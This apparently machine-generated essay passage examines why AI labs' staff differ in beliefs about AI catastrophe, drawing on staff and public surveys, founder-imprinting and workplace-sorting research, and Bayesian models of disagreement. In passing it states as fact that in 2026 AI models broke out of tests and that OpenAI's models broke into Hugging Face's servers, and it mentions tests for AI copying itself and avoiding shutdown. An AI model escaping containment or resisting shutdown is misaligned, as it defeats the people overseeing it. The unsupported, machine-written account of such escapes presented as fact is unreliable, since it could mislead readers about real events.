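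*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박, 2026) describes how the surveys worked. In August 2026, 1,334 Anthropic employees from every department answered an internal poll, about a quarter of the company by LinkedIn's count. The pollster Morning Consult put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and weighted their answers to match the population. Anthropic did not weight its staff's answers, so if enthusiasts were more likely to respond, 91% is too high. The adults could also answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question, and the analysts excluded those answers. The gap between staff and public is much too wide for these differences in method to explain all of it.

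The questions covered what AI will be able to do, how quickly people will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save and whether people who lose their jobs will find new ones. None of them concerned catastrophe. People probably need high expectations of AI to fear that it will escape control, but they can expect a Nobel-level discovery without fearing catastrophe. Zuckerberg, for example, expects superintelligence within a few years and is still much less worried than Amodei.

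Sacher and colleagues think the gap comes from different experience of the technology. Among Anthropic's staff, 59% say AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked.

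Staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can do today but disagreed about 2030. This fits the explanation less well, because if daily use mainly gave staff better information, one might expect the two groups to disagree about the present too. They seem to differ more in how they extrapolate. Staff may have learned to extrapolate as they do by watching one model after another improve. But the belief that models would keep improving also brought Anthropic's founders together, and it has presumably attracted recruits ever since. Working with colleagues who all plan for rapid progress would reinforce that belief.

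The public's expectations also changed, which hiring and departures can't explain. When Morning Consult repeated the question in September with 7,613 adults, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. People seem to have changed their minds, though the surveys didn't follow the same people.

Anthropic could learn more from data it probably has. If exposure raises expectations, heavy users of agents should expect more than light users who joined at the same time. Wilmers and colleagues followed individual employees to see how their output changed as they adopted new tools. Asking those employees about the future before and after adoption, and adding a question about catastrophe, would show whether the tools change beliefs as well as output.

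### A survey that could separate the causes

A better survey would question people before they start the job. It would ask every applicant at several labs, including those who are rejected or turn down an offer, to estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by a fixed date, and ask them again a year later.

Suppose that recruits to one lab put the chance of catastrophe at 15% on average before their first day, and recruits to another put it at 6%. A year later their averages are 20% and 7%, and the average among applicants who ended up outside AI has risen by one point. The gap between the labs is now 13 points, and nine of those existed before anyone started work, so selection accounts for most of it. The second lab's estimates rose no more than the outsiders' did, which suggests that its recruits were reacting to the news. The first lab's estimates rose four points more than the outsiders',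 because of either what its recruits saw or whom they worked with.

To tell whether exposure to models or the influence of colleagues changes beliefs, the researchers could use the order in which teams get access to a new internal model. If exposure is the cause and the order is roughly arbitrary, teams with early access should become more worried before the others do. If colleagues are the cause, newcomers should move towards the average of whichever team they join. Surveying half the staff anonymously and the other half under their own names would also show how much of the apparent agreement is insincere.

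No lab has much reason to run such a study, since lawyers and reporters would want the results. An easier first step would be for a survey like the one by AI Impacts to record each respondent's employer and publish the answers by lab. Fifty respondents from each lab would be enough to distinguish one where 60% of researchers put the risk above 10% from one where 20% do, though the survey wouldn't explain the difference.

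## How long founders' ideas last in ordinary companies

Ordinary companies are better evidence than AI labs of how long a founder's ideas last, because there are thousands of them and many have outlived their founders. Six labs are too few to show this, and five of them still have a founder in charge.

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organizations keep features of the period in which they began. According to Talking About Organizations' *Social Structure & Organizations*, founders can use only the ways of organizing that their society has worked out by then, and these early forms often persist despite efforts to change them. Stinchcombe was writing about eras more than individual founders. *Social structure and organizations* (Stinchcombe, 2000), a reprint of his 1965 chapter, defines "social structure" as the stable characteristics of the society outside an organization.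 By his argument, labs that began at the same time should resemble each other whatever their founders think. Anthropic, Inflection and xAI, which began between 2021 and 2023, did all choose to be public benefit corporations, though xAI gave up that status within about a year.

Later researchers applied Stinchcombe's idea to the choices of particular founders.

### Five ways to start a company

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies began studying young technology firms in Silicon Valley in 1994. Burton and her colleagues interviewed founders for about an hour each and asked whether they had had "an organizational model or blueprint in mind" (Burton 2001, *The Company They Keep*). The 173 firms had started between 1982 and 1994 and had at least ten employees.

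The founders differed on what would keep people at the firm, how to choose them and how to control their work. The researchers sorted the answers into three categories for each of the first two questions and four for the third, which allows 36 combinations. Five of these combinations accounted for 57% of the 154 firms whose founders gave enough detail.

| Model | What keeps people there | How the founder chooses staff | What controls the work | Share of firms |
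|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills for the task | Colleagues and culture | 32.5% |
| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 8.4% |
| Commitment | Attachment to the firm | Fit with its values | Colleagues and culture | 7.1% |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills for the task | Formal procedures | 5.2% |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills for the task | Direct supervision | 3.9% |

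Early Anthropic seems closest to the commitment model, since its first staff came from a small circle with strong shared beliefs. The star model resembles academic science, so a research lab might well start with it.

These firms shared a region, a labour market and many of the same lawyers and investors, yet their founders wanted to run them in different ways. Burton suggests that the founders had learned different habits at school and in earlier jobs. This fits the evidence from *Cultural Spawning* that founders carry over parts of a former employer's culture. Others may have rejected the usual model after an unhappy experience with it. Anthropic's founders may have done some of both when they left OpenAI.

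### What happened when firms changed the model

*Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) used annual turnover figures from 101 of these firms for 1991 to 1995. It compared the founder's model with the one the current chief executive described and counted how many of the three dimensions differed.

Founders' models were less durable than the word "imprinting" suggests. Among firms where a founder was still chief executive, 57% had changed no dimension of the model. Among firms where someone else had taken over, 23% had changed none and 40% had changed at least two. The typical firm was only about six years old when the researchers visited it.

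Changing the model went with higher turnover. In the simplest version of the analysis,

√(annual turnover in %) = 2.59 + 0.66 × (number of dimensions changed).

This predicts that about 7% of staff leave each year if the model stays the same, 11% if one dimension changes and 21% if all three do. Baron and colleagues put the difference between no change and complete change at 3.9 percentage points, which is too low because they square 3 × 0.66 on its own. Changes to the model were still linked to higher turnover after they allowed for each firm's size, age, industry and funding.

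Long-serving employees might leave after such a change because they feel the firm has broken its side of the bargain, and newcomers might leave because the firm no longer matches the reputation that attracted them. The researchers had no records of who left, so they looked at who was still there. For each dimension changed, the share of staff with five or more years at the firm was about 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share with six months or less was about 5.1 points higher. The analysis already allowed for the firm's recent turnover, so this suggests that the long-serving staff were the ones leaving. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and the result for long-serving staff only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

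If the same thing happens at AI labs, a lab that abandons its founders' approach will tend to lose the people who remember it and would defend it, so the next change should meet less resistance.

Turnover was also higher in firms that brought in a new chief executive, but this effect was not significant once the researchers accounted for changes to the model. Employees therefore seem to have objected more to the new terms than to the change of leader. Turnover may have been highest where the first chief executive stayed and changed the model, but the evidence for this is weaker (P = 0.10, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about one time in ten). Baron and colleagues suggest that a founder who made the original promises and then dropped them continually reminds employees how far the firm has strayed. OpenAI resembles this case, because Sam Altman stayed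 in charge while it changed from a nonprofit research lab into a seller of products, and many of its safety researchers left.

The researchers also didn't know when each firm changed its model, so people may have already been leaving, and the firm may have changed its model to keep them. Baron and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because turnover was especially high at some firms that had moved to close personal supervision, which probably wouldn't persuade engineers to stay. Founders were also describing their original intentions years later, and some may have made them sound more coherent than they were.

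### Changing the model and going out of business

*Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) avoided the problem of timing by following 154 firms from the interviews until June 2001. Of these, 28 failed. Changing the founder's model roughly tripled the risk of failure, while hiring an outsider as chief executive made no appreciable difference. None of the eleven firms that began with the commitment model failed.

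They also followed the share prices of 42 firms that went public. Market value grew about 5% a month more slowly at firms that had changed the model without hiring an outside chief executive, and about 3% more slowly at firms that had done both. This fits the idea that a change does more harm when the old leaders make it, although the difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance.

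Founders' ideas may appear to last longer than they do, partly because companies that change them are more likely to go out of business. Suppose 100 firms keep the founder's model and 100 change it, and that 10% of the first group and 30% of the second then fail. Of the 160 survivors, 56% have kept the model, compared with 50% at the start, even though no firm has gone back to it.

Trouble at the firms may also have caused both the changes and the failures. Rigoglioso (2007) reports that firms sometimes switched to tighter controls under pressure from investors, particularly when money was short. Anthropic's founders hold most of the votes, so its investors have less power to force such a switch than investors in most startups.

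### Corporate culture from 2002 to 2021

The Stanford firms were small and young, with a median of about 40 employees. *Set in Stone*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, covers 6,917 companies between 2002 and 2021, nearly all of them much larger. The researchers used a computer to count words and phrases associated with innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork in the question-and-answer part of each company's earnings calls, where executives talk to investors. The total was the company's culture score for the year.

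The quarter of companies with the highest scores began 14.2 points above the quarter with the lowest. Ten years later the same two groups were 8.1 points apart, so 57% of the gap remained.

Li and colleagues then asked how much of the variation came from the company and how much from its chief executive. At 2,587 companies, lasting differences between firms made up 86% of the variation their statistical model explained, and differences between chief executives made up 13%. Many of these companies had only one chief executive throughout, which makes the two effects hard to separate. At 122 companies where at least one chief executive had also run another firm, the shares were 95% for firms and 1% for chief executives.

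The 86% includes anything about a company that stays the same for twenty years, such as its customers, its location and the way it prepares for earnings calls, so it is not a measure of founders' influence. A maker of heart valves will probably talk about quality whoever founded it. But industry can't be the whole explanation, because industry, year and basic financial measures together accounted for only 32% of the variation in scores.

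A more direct test used 1,236 companies that went public during the period. A company that scored one standard deviation higher than another when it went public scored 0.45 standard deviations higher afterwards, with industry, size and other features held equal. The early score was the best single predictor of later scores. But the typical company went public nine years after its founding, when it had already hired most of its staff and perhaps replaced its founder. "Initial culture" here therefore means the culture of a company already older than Anthropic, which is five.

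The effect persisted when Li and colleagues left out the years in which a founder was chief executive or sat on the board. In those results, each extra point at listing went with about 0.5 extra points at first and about 0.33 ten years later. Without the founder, the early culture therefore seems to fade, but slowly. The test may have missed some founders, because the researchers had collected names only for companies that had at some time belonged to the S&P 1500, an index of US shares. Leaving out the years with a known founder removed only a tenth of the observations.

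Founders' own histories also had a small effect. Companies whose founders had started work during a recession scored about 0.9 points lower in their first available year, when the average was 13.4. A company doesn't choose whether there was a recession when its founder was 24, so this is better evidence of a founder's influence than the 86% figure.

Culture seems to have lasted partly because people tended to stay at companies that shared their values. The researchers followed 1.8 million immigrant employees and compared typical values in each person's country of origin with the values their employer emphasised. People were less likely to leave when the two were similar. Country of origin is a crude guide to what somebody believes, but with so many people it can still reveal a real tendency.

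New leaders made little lasting difference to a company's culture score. After a company replaced a chief executive who wasn't a founder, the score shifted for about two years and then returned to where it had been. When a founder handed over to somebody else, the score did not change significantly. Large mergers and accounting frauds had no significant effect either, although one might expect a fraud to make executives talk more about integrity.

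### Which results apply to beliefs about catastrophe

None of these researchers asked anyone to estimate a probability. The Stanford models describe how a firm treats its employees, and the culture scores measure how much executives talk about five virtues. Two labs could have identical scores even if only one expects a disaster. For Alphabet or Microsoft, the score would describe the whole company, whose executives spend most of an earnings call on subjects like advertising and cloud computing. Most of the companies studied are publicly listed, but this is a smaller problem because Li and colleagues found similar persistence at private companies when they scored employees' online reviews.

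The findings about broken promises probably apply best to AI labs, since people join a lab partly because of pledges such as OpenAI's on computing power and Anthropic's on pausing. The Stanford results suggest that dropping such a pledge would drive out long-serving staff in particular, and more of them if the leaders who made it are still in charge. Anthropic is a good test because the founders who made its pledge also dropped it. All seven founders have stayed, and Jacob Coxon, the best-known person to leave, was a newcomer, so the prediction doesn't look right so far. A list of everyone who has left since February, with the year each joined, would be much better evidence.

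Rules about whom to hire should last in a similar way. A founder's preference for recruits who share the company's values can't turn out to be false as AI develops, whereas an estimate of the chance of catastrophe can. At Meta, for example, the view that language models are a dead end faded as the models improved, while Mark Zuckerberg's preference for giving everyone access to AI survived, though he was also still there to defend it.

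The figure of 0.45 also describes how companies compare with each other, which can stay the same even if everyone changes their mind. Suppose staff at one lab put the risk of catastrophe at 20% on average and staff at another put it at 2%, and after an alarming year those averages rise to 40% and 4%. Staff at the first lab are still more worried, as its founders would have predicted, but both averages have doubled. Founders' influence could therefore explain most of the difference between labs even if most of the change over time came from evidence.

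Founders' beliefs may fade faster when the world around them is changing quickly. Li and colleagues cite research on national cultures finding that traditions lasted longer where the climate had been stable across generations, because what suited the parents still suited their children. They suggest that a major technological disruption could similarly weaken a company's culture. AI labs work amid such a disruption, so their founders' opinions about what AI can do should go out of date quickly.

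Opinions about catastrophe may last longer than that. A year without a disaster is only weak evidence that there won't be one, and a disaster would settle the question too late for the answer to be useful. LeCun could dismiss less serious events, such as the 2026 break-ins, as bad engineering, while Dario Amodei treated them as a reason to slow down. As long as the evidence allows both interpretations, a founder's estimate of the risk may last almost as long as a preference about whom to hire.

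## Whether companies fill up with similar people

A founder's preference about whom to hire can preserve an outlook only if it changes who works at the company. The organizational psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that every organization, starting from its founder's goals, repeatedly attracts, selects and loses people, and that each round leaves the staff more alike. He mainly meant alike in psychological traits such as personality and interests, as Jackson and Chung (2008) explain in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, though he also applied the theory to values and attitudes.

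Schneider thought this would harm companies, because like-minded employees become ingrown and resist change. At an AI lab, there could be nobody left to object when colleagues overestimate or underestimate the danger.

### Differences between companies and within them

*Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues, 1998) tested the theory on about 13,000 managers from 142 American organizations. The managers, mostly middle-aged white men, had taken a leadership course where they filled in the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which places people on four scales, such as introversion to extraversion. Personality differed by employer, which accounted for 24% of the variation in scores, or 16% after allowing for industry.

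This doesn't show that the managers at any one company were alike. Suppose that at one lab half the staff put the risk of catastrophe at 5% and half at 45%, while at another lab nine in ten say 5% and one in ten says 45%. The averages are 25% and 9%, and a large survey would clearly show that the labs differ. If the labs are the same size, the employer explains 19% of the variation, much as in the 1998 results, even though the first lab's staff are evenly divided between two very different estimates.

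*Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality* describes a European replication that gave the same questionnaire to 2,745 managers at 165 organizations in 30 countries. For each organization and each scale, the researchers tested whether the managers' scores were closer together than scores picked at random from the whole scale. On the two scales for how people take in information and make judgments, 34% and 39% of organizations passed. On the other two scales, only about 11% did. The paper gives the overall range as 10% to 39%, which is the share of organizations with detectable agreement, not a measure of how much their managers agreed.

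The test could overstate agreement, because real people's scores cluster towards the middle of a scale even when the people have no connection to each other. It could also miss agreement, because more than half of the organizations had fewer than five managers in the sample, too few to easily show convincing agreement. The researchers report that leaving those organizations out made little difference. They also found agreement in 56% to 68% of countries, but agreement was easier to detect within countries because the sample had an average of about 90 managers per country and only 17 per organization.

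The share of variation that the employer explains is a better guide, since it depends less on group size. It ranged from 0.3% to 4%, depending on the scale, while differences between individuals accounted for at least 93% of the variation. The American figure of 24% combined all four scales, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the European effect looks much smaller. If the employer explains 4% of the variation, the spread of personalities inside a typical company is about 98% as wide as the spread across all companies.

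The researchers conclude that the old warnings about uniformity were unnecessary. They suggest that companies often hire people who supply something their colleagues lack, as a team of dreamers might hire someone practical. This seems right for personality but is less reassuring about beliefs. A company has an obvious use for both introverts and extraverts, but it may see no use for an employee who thinks its main product should not exist. The researchers themselves expect values to change more than personality does with a person's surroundings, and to become more alike as an organization matures.

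### Which step matters most

A survey taken at one time can't separate the effects of attraction, selection and attrition, because it covers only people who have applied, been hired and stayed. *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* (Oh, Han and colleagues, 2018) measured personality at several points in time and found that selection contributed most to similarity within organizations, while attraction contributed most to differences between them.

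An AI lab famous for worrying about AI might draw applicants who put the risk of catastrophe at 20% on average, while a rival's applicants average 5%. The labs' average beliefs would then differ even if both pools included people of every opinion. Interviewers would narrow the range within each lab by rejecting applicants who seem furthest from its outlook. If beliefs work like personality, resignations matter less than the public attention to them suggests, and unpublished hiring decisions matter more.

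Earlier evidence on attrition is mixed. Billsberry's *ASA Theory* (2004) reviews a study of 939 executives at American banks and financial companies, in which those who differed most from the rest of the top team in age, education and experience were more likely to leave. But in a study of 344 managers at four British organizations, which it also describes, senior managers matched the typical personality of their organization no more closely than junior ones did. They should have matched it more closely if misfits leave. Samuel Marks reported that senior people at Anthropic are more worried than junior ones, and the British result is a reason to doubt that attrition explains this difference.

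Billsberry's own study tested attraction by comparing the values of 621 applicants to nine British utility companies with those of the companies' employees and senior managers, and with those of people looking for similar work elsewhere. Applicants' values matched the kind of work they were applying for, but once he allowed for that, their values were no closer to those of the particular company. People seemed to choose a type of job and then apply to companies they had heard of or lived near.

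An earlier laboratory experiment, *Do People Make the Place?*, also found only weak support for attraction. Subjects chose between job offers from two organizations. Of the needs the researchers measured, only the need for achievement differed between those who chose one organization and those who chose the other.

Utilities are a poor place to look for attraction, since few people choose a gas company for its values. AI researchers usually know much more about what Anthropic or Meta stands for. But Billsberry's result suggests another reason labs' average beliefs might differ. Safety researchers are far more worried than other AI experts, so if a lab creates more safety jobs, its staff will be more worried on average, even if its engineers and salespeople think like those at other labs. A fair comparison between labs would therefore be between people who do the same work.

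### Twelve years of German careers

In *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations*, Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy (2025) used a large German survey that followed people from 2005 to 2017. They studied occupations instead of employers, but they could test socialization as well as sorting.

The participants rated themselves from 1 to 7 on 15 statements, such as whether they were outgoing. Rossetti and colleagues measured the distance between two people by adding up the gaps between their answers, so the largest possible distance was 15 × 6 = 90. In 2005 the average distance between two people was 23.4, and 22.8 if they had the same occupation.

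The researchers then tested how such similarity comes about:

- **Attraction and hiring selection.** People with more similar personalities entered more similar occupations. On a scale from 0 for the same occupation to 4 for unrelated ones, an extra 10 points of personality distance went with only about 0.02 points of extra distance between the jobs.
- **Attrition.** People who left an occupation had differed slightly more from the stayers than the stayers did from each other. The gap was between 0.05 and 0.35 points, depending on the years.
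- **Socialization.** People who stayed in the same occupation grew more alike than people who stayed in unrelated ones, by about 0.3 to 0.5 points.

All of these effects were tiny. They were statistically significant partly because the researchers compared millions of pairs of people. Rossetti and colleagues say it is unclear which effect contributes most, and their data could not separate attraction from hiring selection. The socialization effect is at least as large in points as the attrition effect, though the two are based on comparisons of different groups. The socialization effect is also a little surprising, because adult personality is thought to be fairly stable. If twelve years in a job can shift someone's personality slightly, a few years at a lab could presumably shift an opinion about AI by more.

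### Political sorting between employers

Political affiliation is more like a belief about catastrophe than personality is, because people can change it, they argue about it, and it affects which employers they respect. The most informative study, *Political Sorting in the U.S. Labor Market* (Chinoy and Koenen, 2024), matched LinkedIn profiles with voter records for 34.5 million American workers.

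The researchers found that a Democrat's or Republican's coworker was 10% more likely than a random local worker to share their party. In an area split evenly between the parties, about 55% of a person's coworkers would share their party, instead of 50%. When the researchers allowed for people's backgrounds, neighbourhoods, occupations and industries, the figure fell from 10% to 3.7%.

Chinoy and Koenen used the timing of job changes to separate sorting from socialization. If two people make the same move between companies, one in 2015 and the other in 2017, the new workplace can have influenced only the first person's party registration in 2016. Any resemblance between the second person's 2016 registration and that of the new colleagues must come from who makes such moves. Among about 1.1 million people who changed jobs, sorting accounted for roughly 80% of the link between a worker's politics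 and the workplace's, and the influence of the workplace accounted for 20%.

That influence affected only people who had not registered with either party. For them, moving from a workplace with no Republicans to one with only Republicans raised the chance of registering as a Republican by five percentage points. This may matter at AI labs, where many employees reportedly have no strong view about where the technology is going. If they resemble the unregistered voters, socialization could account for more than a fifth of the similarity between colleagues. It would probably have less effect on a safety researcher who arrives with a firm estimate of the risk.

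The researchers also tested how much pay people would give up to work somewhere that suited their politics. They showed people pairs of job advertisements with different salaries and language, some of it stressing community and impact. The median Democrat or Republican would give up about 3% of their pay. A quarter of Democrats would give up more than 6%, and workers would give up 8% to 10% to avoid a company that donated to the other party. Pay limits sorting because many people with a mild preference will take a better-paid job even if its politics don't suit them.

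A second study, by Justin Frake, Reuben Hurst and Max Kagan, covers more than 45 million workers. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Democrats are more politically segregated than are Republicans* (2026), the average Democrat's coworkers are 11.7 percentage points more Democratic than the average Republican's. Comparing people in the same place, industry and occupation reduces the gap to 2.9 points. Before those adjustments, the gap was 14.7 points among senior executives and 14.8 among people who donate to campaigns. Sorting therefore seems strongest among people who care most about politics and can choose where they work. It can also be very strong when the work itself is political. Ross School of Business' *Check politics at the door?* reports that about two-thirds of coworkers in coal mining are Republican, compared with about a quarter in environmental groups.

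Employers also contribute to this similarity. *Politics at Work*, a Becker Friedman Institute study of Brazil, found that business owners and workers of the same party were about 50% more likely to work together than under random matching. When an owner changed party, the firm began hiring more members of the new party and far fewer of the old one. This is some of the best evidence that hiring follows the beliefs of the person in charge, because the owner's politics changed while the business stayed the same. Owners also preferred fictitious applicants from their own party to otherwise equal ones.

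### Scientists who built nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapons laboratory is the closest precedent for an organization building something that might kill millions of people. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson began studying the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California in the late 1980s. He had no security clearance, so he shared houses with employees, went to their churches and played in the laboratory's sports leagues.

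Gusterson expected nuclear weapons scientists to be conservatives but found more liberals, some of whom had protested against the Vietnam War. In his talk *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, he reports that they had seldom joined to design bombs. They mentioned the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork, the supercomputers and the lasers. His book *Nuclear Rites*, in a passage reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, quotes a former administrator who thought most employees had simply needed a job and been offered one that paid well.

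Yet Gusterson's scientists largely agreed that nuclear weapons prevent wars and that nobody would ever use them, and this belief made the work acceptable. Most also trusted Western countries with such weapons, but not countries like Iran or North Korea. Anthropic's founding argument has a similar structure, with careless rivals in place of unstable countries. But the weapons scientists said they had no nightmares about nuclear war, while several of Anthropic's senior researchers say openly that their technology could kill everyone.

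Gusterson thinks the laboratory shaped these beliefs after people arrived. Scientists gained standing by running nuclear tests, and each successful test made them more confident that people could control the weapons, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997). One man who had been terrified by an explosion eventually stopped working on weapons. But Gusterson met the scientists only after they had joined, and he found many of them through introductions from colleagues. He couldn't compare them with physicists who had turned the laboratory down, so differences in who joined may explain more of these beliefs than his account suggests.

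He also asked whether they thought about the ethics of their work. People repeatedly told him he was lucky to be talking to them because, unlike their colleagues, they did. They had nowhere at the laboratory to discuss it together. Both outsiders and the scientists themselves could easily have mistaken that silence for agreement.

### How strongly beliefs about catastrophe should sort

Studies of sorting between employers find that it exists but is usually modest. Even a modest effect can produce a noticeable gap between labs. If AI researchers' estimates of the risk of catastrophe have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the employer explains 4% of the variation, the labs' averages have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.04 = 3 points. If the employer explains 24%, it is about 7 points. In both cases, estimates would vary much more among colleagues at the same lab than between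 the labs' averages.

Beliefs about catastrophe should sort people between companies more strongly than personality does, because they bear directly on whether to take the job. An introvert can work happily almost anywhere, but someone who thinks a lab may help cause human extinction has a reason to refuse its offer at any salary. According to leogao, many worried people do refuse to join OpenAI. Leading researchers can also choose between employers more freely than most workers, and they know what the labs' leaders have said.

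However, pay and interesting work attract people of every opinion to the same few labs. The median American would give up 3% of their salary for a workplace whose politics they like, which is tiny compared with what Meta offered some researchers in 2025. Worry about catastrophe also draws some people to the labs, as at Anthropic, and keeps others away. If those two groups are about equally worried, their choices cancel out in the average level of worry at the labs.

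Sorting by belief is therefore probably strong among safety researchers and others who have thought hard about the danger, and weak among the many more engineers, salespeople and administrators who haven't. A survey that counted every employee equally could miss most of it. The effect should be larger if answers are weighted by each employee's power in the company, because many people with firm views lead research teams or hold senior positions.

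## Models of sorting and models of changing minds

Labs can differ in their beliefs about catastrophe because different people work at them. But two labs could keep disagreeing even if nobody joined or left and everybody took the evidence seriously. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how evidence should change a probability, shows why.

### Two labs and one accident

Take one lab where everyone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and another where everyone says 2%. A model then breaks out of a test. Both labs agree that such an accident is three times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as it is otherwise. Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

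new odds = old odds × 3.

The first lab's odds rise from 0.25 (20/80) to 0.75, a probability of about 43%. The second lab's odds rise from about 0.020 (2/98) to 0.061, a probability of about 6%.

Both labs became more worried and gave the accident the same weight, yet the gap between them grew from 18 percentage points to 37. The first lab's odds are still 12.25 times the second's. In log odds, each lab moved up by about 1.1 and the gap stayed at 2.5. A reassuring event of the same strength would have taken the labs to 7.7% and 0.7%, only 7 points apart, with the same gap in log odds. So a change in the percentage-point gap doesn't show whether the labs are persuading each other.

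With enough evidence, the two labs' estimates converge. After three separate accidents of this kind they would be at 87% and 36%, and after eight both would be above 99%. But the estimates look further apart for quite a while first, and converging takes many warnings that all support the same conclusion. The labs also have to agree on what each warning means. Yann LeCun blamed the 2026 break-ins on leaky sandboxes, so he would presumably multiply his odds by something close to 1.

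### When rational people should agree

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, two rational people can't knowingly disagree about a probability. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* sets out the conditions. Both people must update by Bayes' rule and start with the same prior, the probability they would give before seeing any evidence. Their current estimates and their rationality must also be common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

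The theorem works because an honest estimate reveals evidence. Suppose two researchers at different labs both start at 10%, or odds of 1/9. One has seen an unpublished test result that triples the odds, and says 25%. The other has seen a separate result that doubles them, and says 18%. Each can work back from the other's number to the strength of the hidden evidence and combine the two:

1/9 × 3 × 2 = 2/3, or 40%.

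Both should now say 40%, which is higher than either said at first, whereas a compromise would usually fall between their first estimates.

AI leaders don't behave like this or meet the conditions. *The Unilateralist's Curse* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic and adds that it is hard to make honest estimates common knowledge. Mark Zuckerberg has given no estimate, and Jacob Coxon said that executives use milder words with the press than in private.

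In *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision* (2001), the economist Eric Van den Steen applies the theorem in reverse, arguing that people who openly disagree, and know it, must have started from different priors. He doesn't consider this irrational, because Bayes' rule specifies how to revise a prior but not which prior to start with. He cites the game theorist John Harsanyi, who observed that two equally intelligent people with the same information may assign different probabilities to the same event.

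That seems especially reasonable for superintelligence, since nobody has past cases to start from. It is harder to accept for someone whose prior came from chance events in their own life. A researcher at Meta who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%, but realises she would have said 20% if her first job had been at Anthropic, has some reason to trust her estimate less. How much less is unclear, and few people seem to reason this way about their own opinions.

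### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 to find out why people disagree about AI risk. The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 worried people. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The other two sceptics and all the worried participants were experts on the subject. Over eight weeks, both groups read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31.

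They had to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |

The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points but only by about 8% in log odds, and not all of that came from persuasion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to the danger after the release of GPT-4.

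Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic saw a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as the loss of half the population, compared with 40% for the worried group. The groups disagreed much more about when AI would displace people as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

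The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar organization would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, and the concerned participants less worried if it was no. But learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 points to 21.5.

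Much of the remaining disagreement looks like a difference in priors. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the record of more intelligent species, such as humans, wiping out less intelligent ones. The worried group was also more willing to trust an argument with many theoretical steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

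The experiment is weak evidence about ordinary lab employees, because the researchers picked people who disagreed strongly, and found the worried ones through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. An engineer with no firm opinion may be much easier to persuade. The experiment also took place three years before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, which is close to the demonstration the sceptics wanted. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether the break-in changed their minds.

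Academics who work with their opponents often report more changes of mind, though they also seldom abandon their theories. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether such a project had shifted their own beliefs or their opponent's. About 34% described a shift, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated".

Both groups in the AI experiment would find it highly informative if their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would mostly take this as a sign that their peers had learned something new, and that pressure to conform is a less likely explanation. If lab employees respond the same way, a few respected colleagues could change many minds. But a lab whose employees mainly trust each other could stay wrong for a long time.

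### How colleagues explain an event away

People who start with the same beliefs and receive the same news can still reach different conclusions if they talk to different people. In *Shared Models in Networks, Organizations, and Groups*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) assume that people share interpretations of an event and adopt the one that best explains it, given what they already believed.

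Consider the accident from the 20% lab's point of view. On one interpretation, accidents like this happen in 60% of the worlds heading for catastrophe and 20% of the others. Someone who believed that beforehand would have expected an accident with probability

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 28%.

On another interpretation, careless engineers cause such accidents 90% of the time in either kind of world. People adopt this interpretation because it fits much better, making the accident very likely. The first interpretation would have raised their estimate of the risk to 43%, as in the earlier calculation. The second leaves it at 20%, because the accident was equally likely in both kinds of world.

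People who hear more interpretations of an event are more likely to find one that makes it unsurprising. Discussion therefore tends to make people more confident that they understand the event, while moving their beliefs back towards what they were before it. When people talk mainly to those who reacted as they did, each group settles on whichever of its members' initial reactions was closest to that earlier belief. The groups still disagree, though less than at first. By then, a single argument from outside does little to change their beliefs, because each group already has an explanation that fits the facts.

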